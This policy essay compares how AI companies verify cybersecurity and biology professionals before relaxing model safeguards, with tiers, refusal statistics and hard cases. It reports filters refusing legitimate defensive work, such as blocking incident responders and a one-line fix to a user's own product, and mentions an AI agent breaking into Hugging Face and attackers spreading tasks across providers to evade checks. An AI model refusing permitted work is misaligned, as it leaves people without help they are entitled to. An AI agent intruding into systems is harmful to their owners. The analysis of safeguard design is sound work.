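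An agent's actions contain facts that its user may have left out, such as the address of the computer it connects to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives some idea of how much a record of actions can reveal. In July, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company used its own AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. This let it reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. However, the company was the victim analyzing its own records after the damage had happened.

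A check before each action could prevent some of that damage. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) encourages customers to use an automatic reviewer that examines any action needing special permission and can block destructive ones. Customers decide which systems the agent may work on, and organisations can adapt the reviewer's policy. The reviewer should help when an agent strays outside its task, but it is much weaker against a customer who lists somebody else's system as their own.

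Proof of ownership would deal with that lie more directly. Anthropic already requires customers who want to use the programme through a cloud provider to run a command in their cloud account, which shows that they administer the account. A developer could check targets similarly, for example by having the owner put a random code on a website before an agent tests it. Neither company's published application steps include such a check for each target.

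The method has two limits. Someone can control a device without owning it, so the operator with the 2,000 televisions might have passed a test of control. The method also works better for requests for action than for requests for information. An agent can limit its actions to a server the user owns, but once the user has a copy of an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), it may also work on other people's servers.

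### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks on systems and the development of exploits. Individuals can normally apply only for Blue, in these steps:

1. The applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan.
2. They turn on stricter account security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text. They also register a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login.
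3. They verify their identity.
4. They choose which physical key to use for Daybreak.
5. OpenAI decides, considering the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. They fill in a form, an outside company, Persona, verifies the business, and OpenAI checks whether it is eligible and suitable. An administrator then turns on access for particular staff or projects. Red also requires a company-wide login system. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval, OpenAI by default accepts programming requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

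Blue reduces refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models. Red also reduces refusals on the GPT-6.2 models and adds models that OpenAI trained for security work. In August, OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% with Red.

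Blue made little difference because it removes the filters around the model, and the model itself still refuses such requests. The test's requests also go beyond what Blue is for, and the test is OpenAI's own. Still, the result shows how much checking the user can change, since nearly everyone is refused under ordinary safeguards, while nearly every request is answered with Red. The test doesn't show whether Red's users are honest, and a malicious employee of an approved company would presumably get the same answers as their colleagues.

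Approval doesn't remove every refusal. It also doesn't cover outside customers or systems the user neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. OpenAI's pages describe that permission as a condition of use that the customer promises to meet.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has three tiers. Its ordinary models are supposed to help anyone review code and fix known flaws, so the programme is for work that the filters would otherwise interrupt.

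| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Identity or business check, description of the work, promises about account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | The same, with stricter security promises and proof of professional standing | Two weeks, currently longer |
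| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a detailed review with the US government | None |

An individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing company can show an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller company without such proof needs four things:

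- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two certified testers
- a client reference, or a work contract or test report with confidential parts removed, from the past 12 months

These checks are much stronger evidence of an applicant's profession than of their permission to test a particular system. A company team that tests its own employer's systems has to confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance, but it doesn't have to submit each approval. A client reference shows that one client agreed to a test in the past year, which isn't evidence that the next target has agreed.

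Some things are banned in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and any request that states a malicious aim. The ban on denial-of-service attacks applies whatever the user says, so it would have covered the home network operator, but the ban on stated malice catches only people who state it. The bans may also be imperfect in practice. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, got approval within days, apparently before the tiers existed, and found that the ban on ransomware wasn't firmly enforced.

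In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed reasons for rejecting organisations that could apply even to honest applicants. For example, a government might be able to force the organisation to hand over its access, or its main customers might be armed forces, intelligence agencies or police.

### Comparable arrangements in biology

Access in biology is narrower. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. The person applying must prove their identity and affiliation, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The organisation must have ways to report misconduct and a named person responsible for watching for threats from its own staff. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse.

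The rules about staff deal with real biologists who intend harm, a problem that an identity check can't solve. They also shift some of the monitoring to people who, unlike an AI company, know the researcher and can see the laboratory. But the terms rely on an institute to report its own staff, which it has reasons to avoid.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The program gives special access to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

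Anthropic's restrictions on biology depend on the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 passed dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a less capable model. The company promised to open a route for trusted biologists. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered a subscription plan for verified heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, but verification did not loosen the filters, and Fable models would still block professional biology questions. The security programme changes only the safeguards on security work, so it doesn't help biologists either.

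### When filters block defenders

The clearest first-hand complaint from July 2026 came from Hugging Face, which was responding to a break-in, not researching new flaws. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this meant sending real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

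Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* uses the case to argue that security teams should have a model whose provider cannot refuse them, and says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face's account mentions no delay. It says that running the model on the company's computers kept the attack data and stolen passwords in-house, and that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

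The best evidence on research into new flaws comes from OpenAI, which admitted in August that security researchers had complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model available only to approved users. In OpenAI's test, the model completed 57.3% of the advanced requests. Approving users has limited value if the model isn't trained to take that approval into account.

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a blog post by an engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to having to wait for approval, hand over an ID and lose any exemption from data storage to get permission to secure their own service.

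Anthropic's page supports the engineer on at least the first task, because it says that ordinary models can review code and fix known flaws without special approval. The post doesn't specify which request caused the block, so the request may have gone beyond review and repair. The engineer also wanted to find out whether published exploits would work against the service, which Defense Access seems to cover. But if the filter blocked a simple repair, improving the filter would be a better remedy than sending everyone with a bug to an identity check.

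### Four hard cases

A verified professional with bad intentions passes the identity check without lying about who they are. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily. A credential can't identify these people, but account history might, if their work drifts away from what their institution does. Identity checks still have some deterrent value, since people may hesitate to misuse a service that has their name.

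With a shared account, the AI company may know who opened the account but not who is typing. Innocent tasks from several colleagues can look like parts of one plan, while one colleague's bad requests can get lost among everyone else's. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access automatically covers every user. Its higher tiers limit the number of users and admit only people on the team named in the application. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* forbids customers from sharing access with outsiders and makes them responsible for everything that happens through it. That gives customers a strong reason to supervise their staff, but it doesn't identify who wrote a particular request. Separate logins would make that easier to determine.

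New users have no history. Treating them all as suspicious would be unfair to nearly all of them, but trusting everyone would let a banned user start again with a fresh account. Identity checks are most useful for new users because they work on the first day and make a ban harder to escape. Proof of ownership also works on the first day, but professional evidence favours people who are already established. A company that opened six months ago may employ excellent testers but can't yet qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access unless it has one of the recognised proofs.

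An attacker can also get around checks of account history by spreading a task over several providers. Providers could share what they know, but a false alarm at one could then lock an honest user out of all of them. Sharing evidence about confirmed attacks would be less likely to do this than sharing suspicions about customers.

None of the five sources helps an AI company once an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, as one operator described by Talos did after a refusal. Outside checks can therefore prevent only the harm that a commercial model would add to what open models already make possible. Talos argues that open models have closed most of the gap with commercial models in reasoning. If so, the checks protect less than they used to, but they also hinder defenders less, because defenders can use the same open models if they have the computers and staff to run them,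 as Hugging Face did.

### Privacy, exclusion and delay

Account monitoring requires someone to keep the data. Anthropic stores programme members' conversations by default and has people review automatic safety flags. Organisations already exempt from data storage for its most capable models can keep that exemption for internal work, and the company plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. An independent researcher is unlikely to have either option. Storage can also affect other people, because a security worker's conversations may contain a client's passwords or details of an unfixed flaw.

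Independent researchers also lose access to the most advanced help. Both companies normally limit individuals to the lower tier, and OpenAI's lower tier made almost no difference to advanced requests in its test. OpenAI said in August that both tiers were open to approved individuals, but its current rules allow them into the higher tier, Red, only by exception. Anthropic's lower tier is more useful to someone who looks for flaws independently, because it covers confirming them, though not developing exploits as a line of work.

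A two-day wait matters in an emergency, though hardly at all for a planned project. The attackers, for example, spread through several of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. An organisation that might need fuller access during a break-in has to apply before one happens, which favours those with a security team that would think to apply.

Whether the checks are worth these drawbacks depends on what the company would do without them. Almost everyone making the advanced requests in OpenAI's test would otherwise be refused, so verification helps some honest people and leaves those who fail it no worse off. A request for a one-line repair to one's own product should get an ordinary answer without an identity check, and requiring one would mostly add inconvenience. Companies may be tempted to make their ordinary filters stricter once professionals have another way in. That would most affect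 engineers who only occasionally do security work, since they are the least likely to have applied for verification.
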